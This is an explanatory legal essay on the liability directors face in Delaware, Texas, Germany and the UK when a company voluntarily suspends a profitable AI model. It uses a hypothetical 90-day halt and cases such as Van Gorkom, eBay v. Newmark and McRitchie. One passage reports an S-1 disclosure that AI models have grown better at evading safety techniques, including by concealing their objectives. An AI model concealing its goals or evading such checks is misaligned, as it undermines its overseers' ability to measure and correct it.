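# Directors' duties and legal exposure when a company voluntarily halts a profitable AI product

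## What a halt is, who decides it and which law applies

AI developers earn money by selling access to their models, mostly through subscriptions and paid connections to other firms' software. If the people running such a company come to think that a model already on sale may be dangerous, they can stop selling it. The company then loses revenue, and shareholders, customers and suppliers who were counting on those sales may sue. Corporate law determines whether the directors are personally liable for the decision, while contract, securities, consumer and competition law determine what the company itself may owe.

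Much of the relevant corporate law comes from the US state of Delaware. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are both incorporated there.

### What counts as a halt

A halt is a company's own decision to suspend, withdraw or sharply restrict an AI model it already sells, because the model may be dangerous. It may last a week or be permanent. A restriction counts as a halt when most customers lose what they were paying for, such as when a company limits a general-purpose model to a few vetted laboratories. A new filter that blocks a small share of requests is not a halt.

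Holding back a model that is not yet on sale is a delay. It may disappoint investors, but no customers have built their businesses on the model, and the company loses forecast revenue rather than existing income.

A withdrawal on government orders is different again, because the directors have no real choice to defend. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 account of federal control over AI releases. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay written while they were still offline, contrasts the order with what it calls a governed pause, in which a company slows the building of its next model under rules fixed beforehand. The essay notes that outsiders could hardly tell the two apart, since the models would be unavailable either way. Like the June order, a halt removes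 a model after release, but the company chooses it, as with a governed pause. If a company agrees to an official's request for a suspension, that is still a halt, though a board under pressure will have more to say in its defence.

Companies also routinely retire old models. They give notice, offer a successor and expect most of the revenue to move to it. A halt usually comes suddenly, and the company may have no equally good replacement.

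A board considering a halt may also have to weigh the danger of leaving the model on sale against the danger of removing it, as well as the money at stake. After the June order, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security firm Veracode, who objected that businesses were using the same models to find flaws in their own code. Withdrawing the models took them away from defenders as well as attackers.

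### Boards, shareholders and the two duties

A corporation is a legal person separate from everyone who works for it or invests in it. The corporation owns the model, signs the contracts and owes the debts. Shares normally give their holders a claim on any dividends the company pays and on what is left if it winds up, as well as a vote to elect directors. Shareholders do not own the model and cannot instruct the company to keep selling it.

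The board of directors has the power to halt a product, because Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction. In practice, directors meet several times a year, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and decide the largest questions, while the chief executive and other officers run the company day to day. An officer could well begin an emergency halt by switching the model off at night, but the board would decide whether to keep it off for months at a cost of billions. Delaware officers owe the same duties as directors, so the officer who acted first is also exposed to liability.

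Control over a company's board need not match financial stake. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, has one class of shares with ten votes each and another with one. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the voting power before the company sold stock to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). At Anthropic, a purpose trust called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect most of the directors although it has no financial stake. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation sits above the business and appoints every director, and its safety committee can block the company's actions on safety matters, as Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The board of each company formally decides whether to halt a product, but its members know who can replace them.

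Directors manage a business that other people have paid for, so the law requires them to act for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for themselves. These obligations are called fiduciary duties, and Delaware recognises two of them.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves adequately before deciding, and it concerns how they reach a decision more than what they decide. A board that votes for a halt after a ten-minute call, without asking to see the test results or a cost estimate, is in a weaker position than one that read the results, heard from the engineers who doubted them and asked whether a cheaper safeguard would do. Even the careless board may escape liability, because in Delaware only gross negligence breaches this duty, and that means something close to reckless indifference.

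The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and without a conflicting personal interest. A director who votes for a halt while holding a large stake in the rival that will gain the customers has a loyalty problem, even if the board was thoroughly briefed. So does a director who supports the halt for a reason unrelated to the company, such as a private quarrel with its largest customer.

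If directors have met both duties, courts presume that their decision was valid and do not weigh its merits. This is called the business judgment rule. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, must also balance profit against that benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

### Who pays: the company or its directors

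A lawsuit over a halt may target the company, its directors or both. Headlines rarely distinguish between them, but the distinction is crucial for directors.

A business customer might pay for a year's access and lose three months of it to the halt. Its contract is with the company, so if it sues and wins, the company pays, and the shareholders bear the cost through the lower value of their shares. The directors who voted for the halt promised the customer nothing in their own names and would ordinarily owe it nothing.

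Directors pay personally when they have committed a wrong of their own, such as a breach of fiduciary duty or a false statement to investors for which they are legally responsible. In a typical fiduciary claim, the corporation is the injured party, so a director who loses pays damages to the corporation. Since a board is unlikely to sue its own members, a shareholder usually has to bring the case on the corporation's behalf, which is called a derivative suit.

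If a company pays its customers a large settlement after a halt, a shareholder might sue the directors to recover that sum. The shareholder would have to prove that the directors breached a duty, not just that the halt was expensive or even that it broke a contract. Charter clauses and insurance protect directors further. Some plaintiffs may want something other than money. A customer, for example, could ask a court to order the company to restore service.

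### Which law governs

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a corporation, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company has its headquarters. Sherwood News' *Meta mulls reincorporating out of Delaware* notes that most major American companies are incorporated in Delaware and have their head offices elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so a court would apply Delaware law to a claim that its directors had breached their duties.

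Different rules determine which law applies to claims by outsiders. A commercial contract normally names the law that governs it. Federal securities law covers what a listed company tells investors. For consumer and competition claims, the applicable law depends largely on where the customers and markets are, so a single halt could lead to claims under several countries' laws.

| Company | Place of incorporation | Corporate form | Listed on a stock exchange? |
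|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Yes, since November 19, 2026 |
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Delaware | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | No |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Yes |
| Microsoft | Washington State | Ordinary corporation | Yes |
| Meta | Delaware in early 2025, when it was considering a move | Ordinary corporation | Yes |
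| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas | Ordinary corporation with a controlling shareholder | Yes, since June 2026 |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public offering, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, exceeding the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June.

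OpenAI's business became a PBC in October 2025. The company has filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since postponed it. In November, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027. Until OpenAI's shares trade publicly, a halt would not cause a fall in their market price, which is where many investor lawsuits begin.

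xAI has changed its legal form more often than any of the others. It began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company, became a benefit corporation a month later and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has recorded. SpaceX then acquired it with effect from February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If SpaceX's board decided to suspend xAI's models, Texas law would govern the duties of its directors.

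Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and Microsoft in Washington, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), so Delaware decisions would not bind a court hearing a claim against Microsoft's directors. Meta's future state of incorporation is less certain. Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025) relayed a report that Meta had spoken to Texas officials about leaving Delaware, as Tesla and SpaceX had already done. Sherwood News explains that companies leave partly because some of them regard Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, as too friendly to shareholder lawsuits. A company's choice of state can therefore affect how easily shareholders can challenge its board.

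### The 90-day halt

A hypothetical case makes the legal questions easier to compare. An AI company with shares listed on an American exchange is a Delaware corporation and, unless stated otherwise, an ordinary one rather than a PBC. One model brings in 40% of its revenue. Internal tests suggest but do not prove that this model poses a serious danger, and the company's experts disagree about what the results mean. Nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, and no government has ordered anything. The board votes to suspend the model for 90 days while staff investigate, and the company announces the suspension. Its other products stay on sale.

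The uncertainty in the example is realistic, and a board that waits for proof may never get it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

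Anthropic is not the hypothetical company, but its revenue gives a sense of the money involved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Forty per cent of that, about $6.7 billion, is roughly what a 90-day halt would put at risk. The actual loss could be smaller if customers moved to the company's other models, or larger if they left for a competitor and stayed.

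Costs would not fall as fast as revenue, because AI companies rent computing capacity under long contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Axios reports that its contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion over the 90 days. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through xAI, so a supplier with a grievance about the halt might also gain customers from it.

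A halt could cost investors far more than the lost sales. CBS News reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A 10% fall from $2 trillion would erase $200 billion, about thirty times the revenue at risk.

Those who might complain about the 90-day halt include:

- shareholders, who may argue that the directors gave up profit without good reason;
- investors who bought shares relying on the company's public statements and lost money when the price fell;
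- customers and subscribers who paid for a model they can no longer use;
- compute suppliers, if the company tries to reduce or postpone its payments;
- governments, which may depend on the model themselves or may ask why it was on sale at all;
- competition plaintiffs, who may allege that the company arranged the halt with its rivals.

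## How courts review a board's decision to give up profit

Suppose a shareholder of the company in the 90-day example sues its directors, arguing that they gave up 40% of a quarter's revenue over test results that the company's own experts dispute. The judge will first ask whether the directors had a personal stake in the halt, how much they found out beforehand and what they were trying to achieve. If the judge finds no problem on these points, the case ends without the court weighing the model's danger against the lost sales.

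Delaware courts distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery explained the difference in *Trados* (2013) and observed that the standard of review is always more lenient. For example, directors ought to be careful, but a judge usually checks only for gross negligence, so a board can fall short of the standard of conduct without being liable.

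### The presumption and what defeats it

Under the business judgment rule, a shareholder challenging a decision must prove that the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or did not honestly believe that the decision served the company. A bad result alone does not prove any of these. Disney's board hired Michael Ovitz as the company's president in 1995 and dismissed him about 14 months later with a severance package worth roughly $130 million. Shareholders sued and lost after a full trial. The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails* (2006), a memorandum on the appeal, explains that only facts showing bad faith, or a breach of the duties of care and loyalty, overcome the rule's presumption in the directors' favor.

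A shareholder challenging the 90-day halt would probably look for conflicts of interest first. She would check the directors' investments and outside jobs to see whether any director gains when the company's customers leave. Directors' shares in the company itself do not help her case, because Delaware judges regard them as aligning directors with the other shareholders. A director who owns a lot of stock loses money in a halt, as the other shareholders do.

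One conflicted director on a board of nine would not usually change the standard of review. But if the board lacks a disinterested and independent majority, the business judgment presumption disappears, and the directors must prove that both the way they reached the decision and its effect on the company were entirely fair. Since March 2025, an amendment to Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law has made this outcome easier to avoid. If the disinterested directors know about a colleague's conflict and a majority of them approve the decision in good faith and without gross negligence, the conflict alone no longer supports a claim for damages. A director who owns part of a rival should therefore declare it and leave the room before the vote.

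Entire fairness review is demanding, but directors sometimes pass it. Trados was a software company whose board answered largely to venture capital investors. Their preferred stock entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale. The board sold the company for $60 million. Managers took $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders took the rest, and the common shareholders got nothing. The directors had to prove that this was fair, and they did. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders lost nothing.

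A conflicted board could defend a halt in the same way if it could prove the model was likely to cost the company more than it earned. But it would have to prove this at trial, using test results on which its own experts disagree. The business judgment rule is valuable to boards in large part because it spares them such a trial.

Enhanced scrutiny falls between the business judgment rule and entire fairness, and requires directors to show that they acted reasonably. Courts apply it in recurring situations where directors may have subtler reasons to favour themselves, mainly fights over control of the company. A halt would not normally trigger it, but might if the board switched off the company's best model during a hostile takeover bid and the bidder claimed the aim was to block the bid.

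A shareholder who finds no conflict of interest can still try to prove bad faith. Potter Anderson (2006), a Delaware law firm, lists examples of bad faith that the courts gave in the Disney litigation, including a director who intentionally acts for a purpose other than advancing the company's interests. Delaware judges have pointed out that hatred, envy, revenge and pride can lead a director astray as well as greed. Emails showing that the chair wanted the halt to hurt a particular customer would be strong evidence of bad faith, even if the chair made no money from it.

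The shareholder's remaining argument is that the directors were grossly negligent in gathering information. The directors can defeat it without settling the experts' disagreement about the test results, but having known about the disagreement helps them a great deal.

If the shareholder cannot show a conflict, bad faith or negligence, the decision stands unless it is irrational or amounts to waste. In a 2023 case against Disney, discussed below, the court took its definition of waste from an earlier Delaware decision: an exchange of company assets for something worth so little that no reasonable person might make the trade. A halt fits this definition poorly because the company exchanges nothing. It still owns the model and can switch it back on after 90 days. The shareholder might point to the billions the company keeps paying for idle computing capacity, but it signed those contracts before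 the halt and would have owed the money anyway. Permanently deleting a valuable model would be closer to waste, though the board could still say it had removed a danger.

### Long-run value for shareholders

Whether directors acted in good faith depends on the goal they are supposed to pursue. The clearest recent Delaware case on that question involved a shareholder who wanted a company to accept lower profits.

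James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, complained that the company's directors had pursued profit at the expense of the wider economy. He cited press reports that Meta had kept features that increased use of its platforms even after its own staff linked them to misinformation and to teenagers' mental health problems. Most of Meta's shareholders, he pointed out, also own shares in hundreds of other companies, and may lose more from the damage Meta does elsewhere than they gain from its profits. He therefore argued that directors should manage the company for diversified investors.

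Laster (2024) dismissed *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*. Directors owe their duties to a company's shareholders only as owners of that company.

After *McRitchie*, an AI company's board cannot rely on the similar argument that a model that endangers the public also endangers its shareholders, who have children and own stock in banks and hospitals as well as AI companies. Laster explained that shareholders entrust a corporation with their capital, not with their "hopes and dreams".

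The board has a better argument if it appeals to the company's long-term value. Delaware courts have long instructed directors to prioritise that value, because a corporation can exist indefinitely and shareholders cannot normally demand their capital back. Directors may therefore give up income now for greater value later. They may even wind down a business that has no future. Laster's example is a maker of buggy whips whose directors would have served their shareholders by selling the company before cars became common.

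In the figures for Anthropic given earlier, about $6.7 billion of revenue was at risk in a company briefly worth $2 trillion. If a disaster traced to the model would make the company's shares worthless, a halt would pay for itself by reducing the probability of such a disaster by more than 6.7 ÷ 2,000, or about a third of one percentage point. If the halt also permanently reduced the company's value by 10%, it would need to reduce the probability by about ten percentage points. Directors could reasonably disagree about which scenario is closer to the truth. No court would require them to make this rough calculation, but a board that had made it would find it much easier to explain why a halt was in shareholders' interests.

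Directors may consider employees, customers and the public, but only as a means of creating value for shareholders. A company can pay higher wages or give to charity because it expects this to make it worth more. In *McRitchie*, Laster said directors can and should consider how a decision affects society, since a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders. Directors also do not have to follow their shareholders' wishes, as an opinion quoted in *Trados* explained. Even if most investors told the board they opposed the halt, the board could go ahead if it believed the halt would benefit them.

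A board cannot easily justify giving up profit by pointing to long-term benefits for shareholders when it is selling the company for cash. In 1985 the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon were selling it to the highest bidder, and they favoured one buyer partly because it had promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court found that they had breached their duty of loyalty. Looking after creditors may help shareholders later if a company continues in business, but Revlon's shareholders were about to be paid in cash and would have no stake in its future. A board that halted a model during a cash sale of the whole company would face the same difficulty, so it would have to argue that the halt protected the sale price or avoided a liability that might prevent the sale.

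Directors may not seek profit by breaking the law, even when the gains exceed the penalty. Some economists have argued that a company should break a regulation in that case, but Laster wrote in *McRitchie* that this view "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". If selling the model is illegal, directors who stop selling it give up no profit they were entitled to earn for shareholders.

### A board that admits the halt will never pay

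The difficult case is a board that rejects all these justifications. It might record in its minutes that the halt will cost shareholders money, that the directors expect the company to gain nothing in return, and that they are halting the product because the model might hurt people.

The well-known case *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919) suggests that a board that halts a profitable product could lose if shareholders sue. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had an enormous surplus, and Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the company, decided to stop paying special dividends and spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. Ford told the court that the company had made too much profit and ought to share it with the public. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the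 stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue profit but may not replace it with another goal.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a classified advertising site that let most people advertise for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled the company and its board. eBay owned 28.4%. When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinous for an unwelcome buyer to acquire more than a set percentage of the shares. They said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from future owners who would want to make more money from it. The Delaware court struck down the pill. It held that the directors had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had accepted eBay as a shareholder, so they could not defend a policy that openly rejected making money for shareholders.

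Neither case closely matches a halt, though. Both involved controlling shareholders acting at a minority's expense, and neither court made directors pay damages for running the business less profitably. The Michigan judges overturned the part of the lower court's order that would have stopped Ford's expansion. In *eBay* the judge applied enhanced scrutiny to the poison pill because it was a takeover defence, and nobody asked him to make craigslist charge for its advertisements. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* notes that he reviewed another of the directors' measures, which took away eBay's ability to elect a director on its own, under the business judgment rule and upheld it. The directors had a rational business reason for that measure because it kept a competitor away from confidential information.

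Boards have also won cases in which they appeared indifferent to profit. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs baseball team was losing money and, unlike every other major league team, refused to play night games at home. A minority shareholder, William Shlensky, sued to make the club install lights. He alleged that its president and majority owner, Philip Wrigley, had admitted he did not care whether night games would make money. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium.

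That is nearly the admission in the hypothetical minutes, but in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The judges suggested their own business reasons for the decision, noting that a worse neighbourhood might deter fans and lower the stadium's value. Since Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, they left the decision to the directors.

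The Disney case of 2023 began with a dispute over a bill in Florida's legislature to restrict teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. In early 2022, Disney at first took no public position on the bill, and its employees protested. The board held a special meeting on March 8, and the next day the chief executive announced that the company opposed the bill. Florida's politicians retaliated by taking away Disney's control of the special district around Walt Disney World. A shareholder, Kenneth Simeone, demanded internal documents to investigate whether the directors had put their own beliefs ahead of the company's interests.

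In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), Vice Chancellor Lori Will refused Simeone's request for documents. She noted that Disney depends on its staff and creative partners, and held that a board may decide that addressing their concerns is "rationally related" to building long-term value, even if silence might have avoided the retaliation. Disney's shares fell from $145.70 to $91.84 between March 1 and mid-July, but nobody had shown that the company's stance caused the fall. Because Simeone wanted documents rather than damages, he needed only a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. His failure to meet even that standard makes the ruling more useful to boards.

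The successful boards had a plausible link between the decision and the company's own interests, even if the judges had to supply it, as in *Shlensky*. They did not necessarily give up less money than the unsuccessful ones. If a board formally denies any such link, it is very hard for a judge to supply one. *Shlensky* is also an old decision from another state's court, while *eBay* and *McRitchie* are recent and come from the court that would hear a case about a Delaware company's directors.

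Admitting that the company put humanity ahead of its shareholders would also change the kind of claim the directors face. Most large companies have an exculpation clause, which protects directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Meta's directors tried to rely on theirs in *McRitchie*, but Laster replied that if they had knowingly pursued the wrong objective, they might have acted in bad faith, and the clause would not apply. A sincere admission of this kind could therefore expose an ordinary corporation's directors to more legal risk than preparing badly for a meeting. Still, no reported Delaware decision appears to have made disinterested directors pay damages for withdrawing a product out of concern for the public.

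### Why the recorded reason matters

Few boards would need to make that admission, because a model that could seriously harm the public could usually harm the company as well. How easily directors can defend a halt may depend on which of these dangers they discussed and wrote down.

| What the minutes give as the reason | How it could benefit shareholders | Likely treatment in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
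| Victims of an accident would sue the company | Avoids damages and legal costs | Business judgment rule |
| A public failure would drive business customers to rivals | Protects reputation and later sales | Business judgment rule |
| An incident would lead governments to ban or restrict the company's models | Protects its ability to sell them | Business judgment rule |
| Key researchers would resign if the model stayed on sale | Keeps the staff who build its products | Business judgment rule, as in *Simeone* |
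| The model might harm people, and the board expects no benefit to the company | None | Open to a claim of bad faith |

The reasons in the first four rows can hold even when the humanitarian one is weak. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a halt may do little for the public, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the rival's. But the company's own model would not be involved in the misuse, and someone else would have to answer the lawsuits.

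Directors have long defended good works as good for the company. In the early 1950s A. P. Smith, a New Jersey manufacturer of valves and hydrants, gave $1,500 to Princeton University, and some of its shareholders objected. Open Casebook's *The Role of Corporations in Society* recounts the company president's testimony that the gift was a sound investment that would bring goodwill and help ensure a supply of trained employees. The New Jersey courts upheld the donation.

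But the reason has to be genuine. Newmark and Buckmaster also told the court that they were protecting something valuable to their company, and the judge did not believe them. He found that they had never seriously examined whether craigslist's culture made money for shareholders, and that they had adopted the poison pill to punish eBay. If directors' messages from the night before a vote discuss only the future of humanity, a paragraph about the company's reputation that a lawyer adds to the minutes afterward will do little to protect them.

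Directors are safer when their motives are mixed. In a 1989 case that Will cites in *Simeone*, the directors of the media company Time seemed to care about its wider role in society, but the judge saw too little reason to think that this had led them to neglect shareholders' long-run returns. Directors who halt a model can fear for the public, and say so, as long as they also believe that the halt makes sense for the company.

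The pharmacy chain CVS, another Delaware corporation, gave up a profitable product in a similar way. In February 2014 it announced that it would stop selling tobacco at its more than 7,600 stores, and it did so that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion in annual revenue. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, called this the right thing to do, but also argued that cigarettes had no place in a company trying to expand in health care. CVS told investors that it had found other opportunities that should make up for the lost profit.

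No shareholder seems to have sued over CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes. A plaintiff would have had to explain why a health care company could not rationally do so. CVS's decision was somewhat easier to defend than an AI halt would be, because nobody disputed that tobacco was dangerous and the $2 billion CVS gave up was only about 1.6% of its annual revenue. The 90-day halt would cost the AI company roughly 10% of a year's revenue. On the other hand, the AI company plans to start selling its model again within three months, whereas CVS gave up its tobacco revenue permanently.

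### When the board has to act quickly

A board with a good reason for its decision can still get into legal trouble if it acts too fast. On a Saturday in September 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, met for two hours and agreed to sell it for $55 a share, well above the market price of about $38. They relied mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had not seen the merger agreement, and nobody had prepared a study of what the company was worth.

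In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they approved the sale of the company at $55 a share without an adequate basis for judging the price. The court did not have to find that the price was too low. The parties later settled for $23.5 million.

The more urgent a danger seems, the less time directors have to create the record that would protect them. For example, a safety team might call the chief executive on a Friday night with alarming test results, and by Saturday afternoon the directors might have joined a call, heard a summary and voted to suspend the model for 90 days. If nobody sent them the results, asked how reliable the test was or mentioned that three senior researchers thought it was flawed, a shareholder could easily compare them to Trans Union's board.

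But a board can decide quickly without being careless. Courts judge directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a board facing a possible catastrophe cannot wait for a month of tests. In *Simeone*, Disney's board held its special meeting one day before the company changed its position. The minutes showed that the directors had discussed the employees' reaction and questioned the executives, which was enough to rebut the shareholder's suspicions.

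It would be sensible to treat the emergency suspension and the 90-day halt as separate decisions. An officer or the board could suspend the model for a few days, on the limited ground that leaving it on sale might do harm in the meantime. The directors could then meet with the full results, a written account of the experts' disagreement, a cost estimate and a list of alternatives, decide whether to continue the suspension, and set dates for reviewing that decision. If they voted to restore the model, the officer who had switched it off would have to comply, since officers generally have a duty to obey the board.

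Delaware directors face less risk of liability for carelessness than they did in 1985. According to Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, Disney and most other large corporations adopted exculpation clauses after *Van Gorkom*, and the Disney litigation is the closest Delaware courts have since come to making disinterested directors pay damages after a trial.

### Texas, Germany and the United Kingdom

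Texas protects directors even more than Delaware does. Since May 2025, its Business Organizations Code has included a business judgment rule for companies with shares listed on a national exchange and others that opt in. A shareholder must first rebut the presumption that the directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. The shareholder must then prove that the directors breached a duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law.

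Gross negligence is not on that list. If the board of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation, suspended xAI's models after a hurried call, a shareholder could not win damages merely by proving that the directors were poorly informed. The directors would be at greater legal risk if they admitted that they expected no benefit for the company. The admission might rebut the presumption, and a court would have to decide whether knowingly sacrificing shareholders' money for the public good is intentional misconduct, which is unclear because the statute is so new.

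German law gives directors more freedom than Delaware law in their reasons for a halt, but holds them to a stricter standard of preparation. Section 93 of the German Stock Corporation Act protects managers who could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. Most German scholars take the good of the company to include the interests of employees and the public as well as those of shareholders. A management board worried mainly about harm to outsiders could therefore defend a halt more openly than a Delaware board could, provided the halt did not endanger the company's survival.

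In Germany, ordinary negligence is enough for liability, and the managers have to prove that they were careful. The company's articles cannot excuse them in advance. For a German board, deciding on a Saturday call with no papers would be the main legal risk.

The United Kingdom has no statutory business judgment rule. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must have regard to matters such as the long-term consequences, the effect on the community and the company's reputation. The position in *McRitchie* is similar, except that Delaware directors are allowed, but not required, to consider these matters. In either place, a board would find it hard to justify a halt that it expected never to benefit shareholders.

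Section 174 also requires reasonable care, which is a stricter standard than avoiding gross negligence, but in practice British judges are reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tried to sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused to let the case proceed, and the judge emphasised that the directors were the ones who should weigh the competing considerations. ClientEarth wanted Shell to do more about a danger to the public, but the same reluctance would help a board whose shareholders thought it had done too much.

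## How a shareholder suit would run and who would pay

ClientEarth needed the High Court's permission to continue its case against Shell's directors. A Delaware shareholder can sue without permission, even with a single share, but before a judge will review the decision to halt the product, she must show either that the board wrongly refused her demand to sue or that making the demand would have been futile. A suit against directors with no conflict of interest would probably fail at that stage.

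### Asking for the company's records

A shareholder who reads about the 90-day halt in a press release knows little about how the directors decided on it, so Delaware judges encourage her to ask for the company's records before she sues. Under Section 220 of the General Corporation Law, she sends a written demand under oath, stating which records she wants to see and why. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

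A shareholder who demands company records needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. She must also have a credible basis for suspecting it, and Simeone's demand for Disney's records failed for lack of one. A newspaper report that a director bought shares in a rival the week before the halt would help her much more than the fact that the halt will cost billions, which does not itself suggest wrongdoing. In March 2026, in a case about Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court considered when press reports based on confidential sources can support a demand, according to McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*. That matters for AI companies because their internal disputes often reach the press through unnamed employees.

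Even if she wins, she will see less than she would have before March 2025, when Delaware narrowed Section 220. The statute now has a closed list of records, including board minutes, the materials directors received for a decision, and questionnaires about their independence. Informal email, which shareholders used to request often, is not on the list, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). To get anything else, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary. The directors' messages from the night before the vote will usually stay private at this stage.

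A board acting in a hurry could easily lose that advantage. If a company has no minutes of a meeting, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could mean emails or chat messages. Directors who suspend a model on a Saturday call should therefore have someone write the minutes that weekend. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) identifies the first decision under the amended section as *Moran v. Unation*, from December 2025. The company never appeared to defend itself. The opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, awarded the shareholder nearly everything he had asked for, including substitutes for missing records.

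The company can also insist that the records it hands over count as part of any complaint the shareholder later files. She then cannot quote one alarming line from the minutes and hide the rest of the discussion. If the board prepared well, the records may help the defence more than they help her.

### Whose claim it is

Next, the shareholder has to decide whether she is suing for herself or for the company. Since *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), Delaware courts have asked who suffered the harm and who would receive the compensation. When the company halted the product, it lost the sales, and its shareholders lost money only because their shares fell in value. Her claim is therefore derivative, meaning that she brings it on the company's behalf.

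A shareholder would have a direct claim if the directors had violated shareholders' own rights, for example by misleading them before a vote. Investors who bought shares because of false statements may have separate claims under federal securities law.

A derivative plaintiff must have owned shares when the board voted for the halt and must keep them while the case continues, so an investor who bought after the resulting fall in price cannot sue over the decision.

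### Getting past the board

The board controls the company's legal claims, as it does the rest of the business. The shareholder must therefore ask the directors to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Asking seldom helps her. By making a demand, she concedes that the board is fit to consider it, and if the directors refuse, the business judgment rule protects the refusal too. Most plaintiffs therefore argue futility.

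The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to the company's share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover that money from the directors, without first making a demand on the board.

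The court dismissed the suit and laid down three questions to ask about each director:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
- Does the director lack independence from somebody who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

The shareholder can go ahead only if at least half of the directors in office when she sues get a yes on at least one question. On a board of nine, that means at least five directors.

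Voting for the halt does not disqualify the directors in the 90-day example from deciding whether the company should sue, even if all nine did so. If none of them gained from the halt, the first question does not help the shareholder. The second does not help her either if her evidence shows only carelessness, because the court held that a claim covered by an exculpation clause does not create a substantial likelihood of liability. She could prove that the board voted after ten minutes without seeing the test results and still lose because she had not first asked the board to bring the claim.

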